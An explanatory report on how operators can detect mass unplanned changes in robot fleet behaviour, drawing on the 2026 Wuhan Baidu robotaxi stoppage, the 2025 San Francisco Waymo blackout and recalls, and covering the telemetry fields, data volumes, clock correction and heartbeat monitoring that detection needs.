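# Detecting and stopping mass unplanned changes in the behaviour of robot fleets

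## What is a mass unplanned change in robot behaviour, and what can cause one?

A mass unplanned change in robot behaviour is when many robots begin to act differently within a short time and nobody responsible for them intended it. The robots may stop in the road, drive into places they should avoid, fail to return to their chargers or all request human help in the same hour. This can happen because robots of one model usually run the same software and depend on the same servers. Many also share a learned control model, which is a program trained on data instead of built from rules that an engineer wrote. Every robot that uses one of these shared parts is exposed to any fault in it.

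Here, a change is "unplanned" if the operator, the organisation that runs the robots, did not intend it. An intruder's takeover of a thousand machines therefore counts, even though the intruder intended it. If a company orders all its cars off the motorways for a week, the behaviour of thousands of robots changes at once, but the change is planned and does not count. An automatic monitor without a record of the order might well raise an alarm anyway.

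### One robot's day

A wheeled delivery robot that carries meals along pavements might always be in one of four modes, called states. A change of state is called a state transition, and a useful record of one includes its time and trigger. The table below shows the robot's whole state diagram. The command service in the table is the set of central servers that send robots instructions and updates.

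| From | To | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Docked | Moving | The command service assigns a delivery |
| Moving | Docked | The round is finished or the battery is low |
| Moving | Waiting for help | The robot finds no clear path |
| Waiting for help | Moving | A remote operator approves a new route |
| Moving | Stopped by its safety system | A sensor detects a person or object too close |
| Stopped by its safety system | Moving | The way is clear and a self-check succeeds |
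| Stopped by its safety system | Waiting for help | The self-check fails |

On an ordinary morning, the robot leaves its dock at 10:50. A dog runs in front of it at 11:05, and the safety system stops it for four seconds. At 11:20 roadworks block the pavement. A remote operator sends it round the other side at 11:23, and it is back on its dock by 11:50. The robot has made six transitions in an hour, all of them in the table. It transmits each one to its operator, along with its position, battery level and software version. The data a robot sends about itself is called its telemetry.

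An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under a model of normal operation or forbidden by a written rule. If the robot leaves its dock at three in the morning with no delivery assigned, it breaks a rule, because that transition is not in the table of allowed transitions. If it waits for help nine times before noon, each wait is permitted, but nine are very unlikely under a model built from its usual days, which have one or two. Most anomalies have ordinary explanations, such as a marathon that has closed half the pavements in town.

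A compromise occurs when someone unauthorised controls a robot or its command service. It may not produce an anomaly. For example, an intruder could assign the robot a false but plausible delivery. The robot would then go from docked to moving at a normal hour, with the correct trigger in the record.

### How large fleets are

NASA's *Anomaly Detection in a Fleet of Systems* (2012) defines a fleet as a group of systems that share their design, manufacture and intended use. For mass changes, it also matters that a single organisation runs or updates the robots, because one cause usually reaches all of them through that organisation's software and servers. Robots can be affected this way even if their designs are only similar. According to the NASA text, members of a fleet also differ slightly because their parts, manufacturing and usage vary. For example, a robot on a hilly route brakes more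 than the same model on a flat one. An analyst who pools all the data as if it came from one machine can therefore miss a significant change in one robot.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to *Pony AI Aktie* (2026), though this article is from a German stock-market site and is a weaker source. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, ran more than 1,000. Goldman Sachs put the worldwide commercial fleet at roughly 7,000 vehicles in 2025 and projected about 1 million for 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*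 (2026). That projection, a rise of more than a hundredfold in five years, deserves some doubt. But Waymo's plan alone would multiply the number of cars that one fault can reach by five in little over a year.

Warehouse fleets are far larger. Amazon announced its one-millionth robot on 30 June 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that no other organisation runs as many. The robots include several designs, such as the shelf-carriers Hercules and Titan and the newer Proteus, which moves freely near people. A fault in one model's software would therefore affect only part of the fleet. Many of the mobile robots work inside restricted areas, where a sudden change of behaviour would mostly delay parcels, but the same change in a robot like Proteus could injure someone.

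Published counts of humanoid robots mostly measure shipments rather than fleets. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, including 9,700 from the Chinese maker AgiBot (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). The year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). AgiBot said in September that it had produced 20,000 robots in total (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Those robots belong to many owners, and they form one fleet only to the extent that AgiBot still updates them. A clearer example of a single fleet is the Chimelong group of amusement parks in China, where Vedomosti expects about 1,000 AgiBot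 robots by the end of 2026.

Home robots, mainly vacuum cleaners, sell in the millions every year, so the largest makers can probably reach more machines with one update than Amazon can. Their fleets are smaller than their total sales, though, because some owners throw old machines away or never connect them to the internet.

The calculations from here on use an invented fleet, because it is easier to handle than any of these. It has 4,000 robots, about as many as Waymo had in October 2026. Each robot makes an average of 0.05 unexplained stops a day, or one every 20 days, so the fleet averages 200 a day (4,000 × 0.05). An unexplained stop is one for which the telemetry shows no ordinary trigger, such as a person in the way. The rate of 0.05 is made up.

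### Why shared faults do not average out

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail through one shared cause. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical causes, and warns that a classical reliability model may dangerously underestimate the risk. If each of two pumps fails on one day in 100, multiplying the probabilities gives one day in 10,000 for both failing together, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same careless mechanic services both pumps and his mistakes cause most of the failures, both can fail together on close to one day in 100.

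In a fleet the difference is larger still. Suppose that stops in the invented fleet have unrelated causes, such as a worn wheel on one robot and a muddy lens on another. The daily total then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description for counts of independent and individually rare events. Its standard deviation, the typical distance of a day's total from the average, is the square root of the average. For an average of 200 stops, that is about 14, so the total lies between roughly 172 and 228 on about 95 days in 100. This holds even if some robots stop more often than others, because independent Poisson counts with different rates still add up to a Poisson count.

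The daily total varies less, relative to its average, in a larger fleet. With 40 such robots, the average is 2 stops a day and the standard deviation is 1.4, or 70% of the average. With 4,000 robots, the standard deviation is 7% of the average. If the robots stopped completely independently of one another, the larger fleet would have a day with 300 or more stops about once in a hundred million years.

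A shared fault might also give every robot one extra stop on an average of one day in 1,000. Each robot's rate would then rise from 0.05 to 0.051 stops a day, a difference too small for anyone to find in that robot's records. The fleet's average would rise from 200 to 204 stops a day, but on a day when the fault occurs, the total would be about 4,200.

If a shared fault has probability *q* of occurring on any given day and stops all *N* robots, it contributes *N*√(*q*(1−*q*)) to the standard deviation of the daily number of stops. This contribution grows in proportion to fleet size, while that of independent faults, √(0.05*N*), grows only with its square root. With *q* = 0.001, the two are nearly equal for 40 robots, at 1.3 and 1.4 stops, but for 4,000 robots they are 126 and 14. An operator that has run 40 robots without trouble has therefore learned rather little about the risk of running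 4,000.

Real fleets fall between these cases. Rain, school holidays and roadworks each affect many robots mildly, so daily totals will spread wider than 14 even when nothing is wrong.

Spare robots do not help much either. As the University of Idaho text explains, a shared cause undoes the benefit of redundancy by creating a single point of failure. An operator with 400 robots in reserve can replace every machine that has a worn wheel, but if the reserve robots run the same faulty software, they will stop too.

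A common cause can also be present long before it has any visible effect. The database of common-cause failures at commercial reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains with the Idaho National Laboratory includes components with deficiencies that would have made them fail if a demand signal had come. Robot fleets have the same problem. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. There was about one incident for every 300 cars recalled.

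The Waymo case is a borderline example, since the fault caused scattered incidents over two months rather than one sudden change. It still shows that counting events can miss a fault. Thirteen extra events in two months would be too few to notice among the invented fleet's 200 stops a day, but these stand out because of what the cars did.

### Five causes

Five kinds of cause can produce a mass change:

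- A faulty update. The operator sends out new navigation software, and every robot that installs it begins to treat wet paving as a kerb and stops.
- An old design flaw that a shared event triggers. Every robot has carried the flaw for months without harm until one event exposes many of them to it together, as a power outage did to Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025.
- Failure of a shared service. The server that supplies street maps goes down, and robots in perfect mechanical order halt because they cannot plan a route.
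- Compromise of the command service. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password orders every docked robot onto the street at three in the morning.
- Compromise that spreads from robot to robot, as a computer worm does. An intruder takes over one robot, which then passes the hostile code by radio to each robot it meets, a route that security researchers reported in 2025 in several models by the Chinese maker Unitree.

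The shared service can be more complex than a map server. Amazon coordinates the movement of its warehouse robots with DeepFleet, a set of AI models that Infobae compares to the traffic lights of a congested city. A fault in DeepFleet could jam robots that have nothing wrong with them. The number of robots jammed would depend on whether the warehouses run separate copies of the models and whether those copies receive changes on the same day.

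Causes also combine. If a design flaw leads 1,000 robots to request help within an hour during a storm, the remote operators cannot answer them all. The flaw has then caused a service failure too, and robots that needed only a brief confirmation stand in the street.

Several of these causes are hard to tell apart from outside. A faulty update and commands from a compromised command service both reach the robots through the operator's own servers, apparently with the operator's authority, and a bystander sees the same misbehaviour in either case. A design flaw triggered by a local event resembles the failure of a shared service, because both can affect many robots in one district at once. A power cut, for example, may put out the traffic lights and take down the mobile network at the same time.

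A faulty update can look like a spreading compromise. Careful operators release updates in stages, sending an update to growing shares of the fleet with a check before each step. If the checks miss a fault, the number of affected robots climbs over hours or days, much as it would with a worm. A spreading compromise can also look like a sudden outage, because an intruder can leave the hostile code idle until a set hour.

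The first official explanation may not narrow down the cause either. After more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in Wuhan, the police attributed it to a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times. That description fits any of the five causes.

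## Who noticed first when real robot fleets failed together?

In Wuhan, the first people recorded as noticing were members of the public, who began calling the police at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 about Baidu robotaxis blocking the road. An alarm may have alerted Baidu's staff well before then, but companies seldom publish their alarm logs. An operator's public silence therefore does not show that its alarms failed, in Wuhan or in the other cases below.

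The detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Outsiders can rarely measure it, but they can sometimes set an upper limit on it, because staff who react to a fault must have noticed it by then. An automatic reaction is weaker evidence, because a car can display a fault message on its screen without any employee knowing about it.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police said the public's reports began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode gives 8:57 as the time the robotaxis stopped, but that is probably a little late, since somebody had to come across a stationary car before calling.

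One passenger's account suggests that the failure began most of an hour before the first police report. In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Mr Lu says his car stopped in the middle of an elevated road and stayed there for nearly two hours, until it drove itself to the shoulder at about 10 p.m. Taken literally, this means that it stopped soon after eight. But *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes a passenger named Lu Guanggu, probably the same man, whose whole journey took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. Mr Lu got away at about 11, after police and an Apollo Go driver reached him, so a two-hour journey would have begun at about nine. The first cars stopped at some time between about 8:00 and 8:57, and these accounts do not narrow it further.

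At least two passengers noticed trouble before their cars stopped. A Ms Zhou, also in HK01's report, said that messages in the car warned of a fault from the time she got in and told her not to open the door. The car drove on for more than ten minutes before it stopped. If she remembered correctly, the car's software had already registered a fault when she got in, but she could not have known whether the warning also reached Baidu's servers. In an interview with the Chinese outlet Red Star News, repeated in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), another passenger said the car followed the right route but ran a little jerkily from the start, then stopped suddenly after a corner.

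The Red Star News interview also contains the best evidence of when Baidu's staff knew. The car's screen displayed a message saying that there was a malfunction and that staff would arrive within five minutes. The Los Angeles Times also reported this message. Nobody came. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, and within seconds an agent answered, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. Customer service therefore seems to have had an explanation about ten minutes after this car stopped. However, the passenger did not say what time the car stopped, so the interview does not show whether Baidu or the police knew first.

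Other passengers had far more trouble getting through. Mr Lu's calls from the back-seat screen cut off every time. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) that another passenger rang the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in Lu Guanggu's car gave a "network issue" as the cause.

Wang reports that his app showed the trip as active throughout this time. This was technically correct, since he was still in the car and had not arrived. But the status is the same whether a car is driving normally or stopped in a fast lane, so an operator who watched only trip status would have seen nothing wrong.

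Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, let the passengers out and towed the vehicles away. TechNode reports that they had freed everyone by the early hours of 1 April. Several drivers had rear-ended stationary robotaxis, but nobody was hurt. Customer service told Wang that operations had resumed, but on 1 April it also confirmed to Chinese media that the service had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan, and that suspension lasted.

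A traffic police officer gave the count of at least 100 cars in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The share of the fleet that stopped is less certain because reports of the fleet's size differ. The Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives Baidu about 400 cars in the city, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000. On these figures, somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the cars stopped. A full explanation also has to account for the other cars, which either kept going, stopped somewhere harmless or were off duty.

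At the made-up rate of 0.05 unexplained stops per robot per day, a fleet of 400 to 1,000 cars would average one or two stops an hour. A hundred in one evening would stand out without advanced statistics, as long as reports of them reached the operator's servers.

### What stopped the cars in Wuhan

The police suspected a system failure and said they were still investigating. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings. In July Bloomberg reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily wrote on 5 September that Baidu still had not disclosed them.

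Several unofficial explanations have circulated in the meantime. Customer service blamed the network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a driving software fault, since many cars had stopped at the same time. An unnamed person in the industry told The Paper that the cars' safety self-check had probably stopped them after they met an unexpected condition.

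These three accounts are compatible. Loss of the network could have been the unexpected condition, and the self-check could have stopped the cars in response. A commentary published in July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), combines them this way and presents the result as fact, but it names no source. Lu Guanggu's experience gives some support to Zhu's view. His car pulled off the carriageway after the SOS system responded, so its driving software could evidently still steer it through traffic.

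The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, gives a fourth explanation. It reports that a preliminary investigation blamed Baidu's own engineers, who had allegedly ordered moving cars to stop where they were, without authorisation, to collect data. This would explain why only part of the fleet stopped, because engineers can address a command to selected cars. It fits less well with Ms Zhou's ten minutes of fault messages. NOWnews' second-hand account remains unconfirmed. It said that investigators expected to finish their final report by the end of May, but Bloomberg's July article still described the cause as undisclosed.

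Baidu's engineers could probably have told these explanations apart quickly, because each would leave different traces. Connected machines commonly send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals, so that a missing message indicates a problem. If the network had failed, the heartbeats from about 100 cars would have stopped when the cars did, or earlier. If the server had sent a stop command by mistake, the heartbeats would have continued and the command would appear in the server's log. If the fault had been inside the cars, each car would have produced error codes, the heartbeats would have continued, and the log would show no stop command.

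The network explanation also describes the failure that an operator could most easily miss. If the servers that receive heartbeats fail along with the connection, a control-room display may keep showing each car's last known position and state. The cars would then look healthy to staff, who might well first learn of the problem from a police call.

### The permit freeze and the slow return

The stoppage affected the whole Chinese industry. AsiaOne's *China orders safety checks on smart vehicle road tests after robotaxi incident* reports that on 14 April the industry ministry ordered local authorities to inspect their road-test programmes and strengthen oversight. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg article citing unnamed sources, reported at the end of the month that China had also suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles.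 The suspension reportedly prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting test projects or entering new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, but the suspension applied to them too.

The freeze lasted about three months. Regulators finished their review of the industry in late June, and by 24 July some cities had begun issuing permits again, according to The Star. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. This information also came from people Bloomberg did not name, and the ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

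In early July, Wuhan residents began photographing Baidu's cars back on the road, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August passengers could hail them in three districts, 凤凰网科技 reported. In one of these, Caidian, users could place an order but waited a long time without any car accepting it, according to FintecDaily. The service took four months to return even in part, although passengers had been out of danger within hours.

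### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of PG&E, the local utility, blacked out roughly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday. The blackout was obvious without a fleet monitor. Waymo's cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and bystanders posted videos of them, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time.

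Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains how the cars got stuck. Their software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars can handle this alone, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm its choice. The blackout produced so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

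Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and it says that they worked well in smaller outages. Simple arithmetic shows how this can be true and still give little warning of what a large outage will do. Suppose that the remote staff can answer 60 requests an hour. If a small outage brings 50 an hour, they keep up and the cars hardly wait. If a large one brings 90 an hour, the backlog grows by 30 every hour. After three hours 90 cars are waiting, and the last in line will stand at its junction for an hour and a half. The requests have not quite doubled, but the wait has gone from minutes to hours. (These numbers are invented. Waymo's account does not state how many requests its staff received or how many cars were stuck.)

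The requests went straight to Waymo's employees, so the company probably had evidence of trouble before the first video appeared. But an employee answering requests one after another may not recognise them as a single event, because each concerns one car at one junction and can look like an ordinary query. The length of the queue in each district would show the common cause much sooner.

Waymo's account gives no clock times, so the time between events is unclear. The company paused its service as city officials urged people to stay off the streets. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed a day later, according to the Cyprus Mail, and Waymo issued its explanation on the Tuesday. It also announced fleet-wide software updates that would give each car information about regional power cuts, so it could cross junctions more decisively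 when the traffic lights were out.

The two regulators that license robotaxis in California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the incident. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued that the federal government should regulate remote assistance and make sure companies have a backup for it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was more worried about an earthquake, which would cause the same overload when emergency services most needed clear roads. Both wanted operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Their proposal makes sense because a fleet that doubles without more remote staff can be overwhelmed by an outage it could previously have handled.

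Accounts also differ on what state the waiting cars were in. The industry source in The Paper described the San Francisco stops as a "minimal risk" manoeuvre that local rules require. A minimal risk condition is the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, such as parked off the road. But according to Waymo, many of the cars had not ended their trips and were waiting for a reply. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the episode proved the term needs a minimum standard, because the cars appeared to stop in intersections and live lanes. If monitoring software records both waiting cars and cars that cannot continue as "stopped", staff cannot tell which need an answer and which need a tow truck.

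### Faults that build up over weeks

The timeline is much less precise for the freeway fault behind Waymo's recall of June 2026. The known cases began in Phoenix in April and continued in San Francisco in May. The recall became public on 18 June, between seven and eleven weeks after the first known case. Waymo attributed the cases to its software and restricted freeway driving, while the cars continued to work on ordinary streets. The May cases imply that Waymo either imposed the restriction after them or did not at first apply it in San Francisco.

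ABC7 San Francisco does not report who spotted the first case. It could have been a road worker, a passenger or an engineer at Waymo. According to the federal filings, a permanent fix was still "under development" when the recall was announced, so the restriction served as a substitute for a repair. When a fault lies in learned or complicated software, an operator can often forbid the situation in which it appears long before engineers can correct the behaviour.

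Waymo had issued another recall in December 2025, over the way its cars behaved around school buses. Like a car that drives through a row of cones, a car that drives past a stopped school bus continues its trip without halting, calling for help or losing its connection, and the passenger may well arrive on time.

### How each fault would appear in telemetry

The table shows what an operator could expect to find in each case. Everything in it except the events themselves is inferred, because neither company has published its telemetry.

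| Event | Changes of state | Other traces | Likely outside witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan stoppage | About 100 cars go from moving to stopped and stay there | Missing heartbeats, a stop command or error codes, depending on the cause | Passengers and other drivers, within minutes |
| San Francisco blackout | Many cars go from moving to waiting for help, and wait unusually long | A growing queue of requests, all from the area without power | Anyone at a blocked junction |
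| Freeway work zones | None; the car remains in the moving state | A path through a closed lane, cones in the camera images | Road workers and police |
| School buses | Possibly none | A bus with flashing lights in the camera images, and no stop by the car | Bus drivers and parents |

A count of cars in each state would be enough to raise an alarm for the two stoppages. The count would have to include cars that had stopped reporting, and breaking it down by district would help, but it would not require knowing what the cars were doing on the road.

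Counting states would not reveal the work-zone or school-bus faults. An operator would need a written rule, for instance that no car may enter a closed lane, and a way to check each trip against it. The car's own data may be of limited use for this check, because a car that enters a closed lane has presumably failed to recognise that the lane is closed. It is then likely to report the lane as open, and an automatic check that relies on this report will miss the fault.

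The check therefore needs information from somewhere else. A server could compare the positions of all the cars with the road authority's list of closures every few seconds, but it would miss roadworks that the authority had listed late or in the wrong place. Staff could also review camera recordings, but the known cases were so rare that a small random sample would almost certainly contain none of them. Reviewers would have to choose recordings from places where the fault could occur, such as freeway stretches with roadworks, so somebody must already suspect what kind of fault to look for. A complaint from a road worker or a bus driver can raise that suspicion if someone at the operator reads such complaints together and notices when two of them describe the same behaviour.

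## What must each robot report for a change to be visible?

Counting robots by state is easy once their reports are in one place, but collecting the reports takes several steps, each of which can lose, delay or distort them. Suppose that at 14:03:07 one delivery robot in the invented fleet mistakes a puddle for a kerb, finds no clear path and goes from moving to waiting for help. The operator's staff need to know whether this is an isolated mistake or whether the robot's new software makes all the others do the same.

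### From the robot to the alarm

Microsoft's *Fleet Intelligence* describes a path for such reports through the company's cloud services. It is a vendor's design, and Microsoft's *Repository Architecture* lists it under future and ongoing work, so it is no evidence of how well such a system performs. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has a similar design in beta. With one detail from Canonical, the path has five steps:

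1. On-board event. A program on the robot, called a telemetry agent, writes a record of the change of state.
2. Local buffer. The robot stores the record until it can send it. In Canonical's *COS for robotics components*, an agent records data on the robot, uploads it and then deletes old recordings.
3. Message broker. The robot sends the record to a broker, a server that passes each message to every program that has subscribed to its topic. Both the robot and the broker use MQTT, a compact message format for machines.
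4. Central store. A cloud service collects the records of all robots, so that staff can search them together.
5. Detector. A program compares the records with a rule or with normal behaviour, and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

Microsoft's detector mainly checks whether a learned control model is getting worse at its job. It compares figures such as the share of successful grasps with results from tests before release, and it can start retraining the model automatically. Automatic retraining is convenient if a warehouse has new shelving, but after a compromise it could train the next model on an intruder's data unless somebody checked the data first.

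Somebody also has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. In the 2026 forum post *Anomaly Detection. Beta testers wanted*, an engineer who did this for a maker of robotic dishwashers calls it tedious to set the limits for each signal by hand and keep adjusting them.

### The transition record

A useful record of the robot's stop in the rain would contain the fields below. The examples are invented.

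| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new state | Moving, waiting for help | Counting robots by state and finding forbidden transitions |
| Trigger | No clear path | Separating a blocked robot from one that a person has paused |
| Time | 14:03:07.250 | Seeing whether robots changed together or one after another |
| Place | Street and district | Finding a shared local cause, such as a power cut |
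| Software and model version | Navigation 8.2, control model 31 | Comparing robots that have an update with those that do not |
| Configuration | Map 114, top speed 6 km/h | Finding a change that arrived without a software update |
| Source of last command | Order 48213, dispatch server | Tracing an order back to the person or program that gave it |
| Safety-system status | No emergency stop, nothing too close | Separating a safety stop from a decision by the navigation software |
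| Human interventions | None | Excluding ordinary causes, such as a technician at work |

Without the version field, a change that affects only some robots can be hard to see. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 robots have a new version that doubles their combined unexplained stops from 20 to 40 a day. The fleet's total rises from 200 to 220, which is within its ordinary variation. Counting stops separately for each version makes the doubling easy to see.

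Common software does not supply all of these fields by default. The *TransitionEvent* in ROS, an open-source framework that many robots use, contains only the time, the transition, the starting state and the end state. Staff could learn from these records that 900 robots had stopped, but not that all 900 had installed the same update.

VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) comes much closer. VDA is the German car industry's association, and its interface is a voluntary standard for driverless transport vehicles from different makers. Each robot sends a state message at least every 30 seconds and whenever something relevant changes, such as when it starts or stops driving or its safety system intervenes. The message includes the robot's position, current order, active errors and operating mode, which shows whether a person has taken over.

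Some details could still mislead an analyst. The "version" in the state message is the interface version, while the robot's software version is in a separate message, the factsheet. A server with an old factsheet would record the new version's stops under the old version. The "paused" field has the same value whether someone pressed a button on the robot or a server sent a command, so the analyst must also check the list of commands the robot received. While a robot is starting up, its state message may be incomplete or invalid, so an update that restarts thousands of robots could produce thousands of such records even if nothing is wrong.

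Configuration should have its own field because a wrong setting can stop a robot just as a software bug can. The log format of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, described in *Onboard Message Log Messages*, stores each setting's default beside its current value, so an altered setting is easy to find. The University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations* includes configuration and operator logs among the inputs for a detector, which could then ignore planned changes.

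### How much data 4,000 robots produce

If each robot sends a 200-byte record every three seconds, the fleet produces about 23 GB a day (4,000 robots × 200 bytes × 28,800 records). A laptop with a 1 TB drive could store six weeks of it. Camera and other sensor data, at 1 MB per second from each robot, would come to about 346 TB a day, or 15,000 times as much.

The smaller figure depends on the message format. VDA's messages are text with every field name written out, so one might easily take up 2,000 bytes. If each robot sent one every 30 seconds, the fleet would also produce 23 GB a day. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, estimates that a temperature reading takes about 57 bytes over MQTT and 400 to 800 bytes over HTTP, the protocol used for web pages, because HTTP adds long headers. Adding 400 bytes of headers to each 200-byte record would increase the fleet's 23 GB to 69 GB.

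Engineers tend to send small summaries continuously, keep detailed recordings on the robot and fetch them only when something has happened. Aguiar Noury's *A look into Ubuntu Core 24* (2024) describes a Canonical design in which a robot streams live data only while someone has the viewing page open. Similarly, ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* explains that the user can pause the bulky sensor log on board while the autopilot still records events, mode changes and warnings.

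In the invented fleet, a robot might upload 120 MB of sensor data for each unexplained stop, covering the two minutes around it. On an ordinary day with 200 stops, this adds 24 GB. On a day when a shared fault stops every robot once, the same rule would produce about 500 GB of uploads, perhaps within a few minutes and over a failing mobile network. A better rule would fetch recordings from 50 of the affected robots, a total of 6 GB, and leave the rest on board until the network is free.

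A robot that records 1 MB per second fills a 1 TB onboard drive in under 12 days. Waymo's freeway recall came at least seven weeks after the first known case, and a robot that overwrote its drive every 12 days would have lost the evidence by then unless someone had saved it. Such a fault may not trigger an upload either, so staff need to be able to request a recording by place and time.

Another way to save data is to send fewer measurements. The University of York guidance covers robots in general, but its test case was underwater gliders, which may have to report by satellite. The detector worked about equally well with fewer measurements. This may not hold for robots on pavements. If a delivery robot reported its state only once a minute, its reports would miss about 14 of every 15 four-second safety stops. Sending a message whenever the state changes, as in VDA's interface, avoids this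 problem.

### Wrong clocks and missing records

Suppose a mistaken command stops 100 cars within two seconds. If their clocks are wrong by up to a minute in either direction, their recorded stop times will span about two minutes, and roughly half of the cars will appear to have stopped before the command. An investigator could take this for a fault that spread from car to car.

An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day if nothing corrects it. ArduPilot therefore stamps each log entry with the time since start-up, in microseconds, and records the clock time separately. The time since start-up does not jump when the software corrects the clock, so it preserves the order of events on one robot. To compare robots, the server needs an estimate of each clock's error, which it can calculate if every upload includes the time it was sent. If an upload is stamped 14:10:00 but arrives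 at 14:10:40, and the network normally takes under a second, the robot's clock is probably 40 seconds slow. The server can then add 40 seconds to every time in that upload.

The server should also keep the time each report arrives, but it should not sort events by arrival time. If a district loses its network from 14:00 to 14:40, the reports of all stops during those 40 minutes arrive together at the end. A detector that used arrival times would report a mass stoppage at 14:40 that never happened.

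Under VDA's interface, robots don't resend state messages that get lost. The next message gives the server the current state, but if a robot stopped and started again in the meantime, the server has no record of the stop. Messages are numbered consecutively, so the server can count the missing ones and request the robot's on-board log. That log may also have gaps if entries come faster than the robot can write them. ArduPilot keeps a count of these lost entries.

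### Silence as evidence

When a robot connects through VDA's interface, it leaves a message called a last will with the broker. The robot and the broker exchange heartbeats, and if the connection breaks unexpectedly, the broker publishes the last will to the server. A robot that disconnects on purpose first reports that it is going offline, so the server can distinguish a robot that someone switched off from one that lost its connection. The time in the last will is outdated because the robot wrote the message in advance, so the server must record when the message arrived.

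A robot may keep moving after it loses its connection. A VDA robot continues its order up to the last point the server has released, while other designs stop the robot when heartbeats from the server cease. A working connection is also weak evidence that a robot is healthy, because the program that sends its heartbeats can keep running after the navigation software has crashed. VDA therefore rules out using the connection message as a health check.

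Last known values can also hide an outage, as in the network explanation for Wuhan. Microsoft offers a broker that stores the last value of each topic and sends it to any program that subscribes later, so a dashboard opened an hour into an outage may still show the robots as healthy. Showing each value's age next to it would prevent this mistake.

One missing message means little. If 4,000 robots each send a message every 30 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random, about 115,000 messages go missing every day. Two consecutive losses would occur about 1,150 times a day, and three about 12 times. An operator that waits for three missing messages gets far fewer false alarms, but learns of a real loss of contact about 90 seconds after the last message.

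Silence from many robots at once is much stronger evidence than silence from one. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 4,000 is out of contact 1% of the time, in tunnels or behind tall buildings. On average, 40 are silent at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 6 if their silences are independent. A hundred silent robots would be far outside that normal range. But robots in one street depend on the same mobile mast, so their silences cluster, and the operator would have to measure the normal spread instead of calculating it.

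The last records from the silent robots can narrow down the cause. If the robots were all in one district, a power cut is plausible. If they were spread across the city but used the same mobile network, a network fault is more likely. When the entire fleet falls silent in the same second, the fault is probably in the operator's servers. An operator can check this with a few small computers outside its premises that send heartbeats as if they were robots. If those heartbeats have also stopped arriving, the robots may be fine.

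### When a compromised robot reports that it is normal

All of this assumes that the robots report truthfully. An intruder who controls a robot's main computer can make it report "docked, battery 96%" while it drives down the street, or resend yesterday's messages with today's timestamps. Encryption does not prevent this, because a valid certificate shows only that a message came from a particular robot's computer, which the intruder controls. VDA's interface does not cover cybersecurity.

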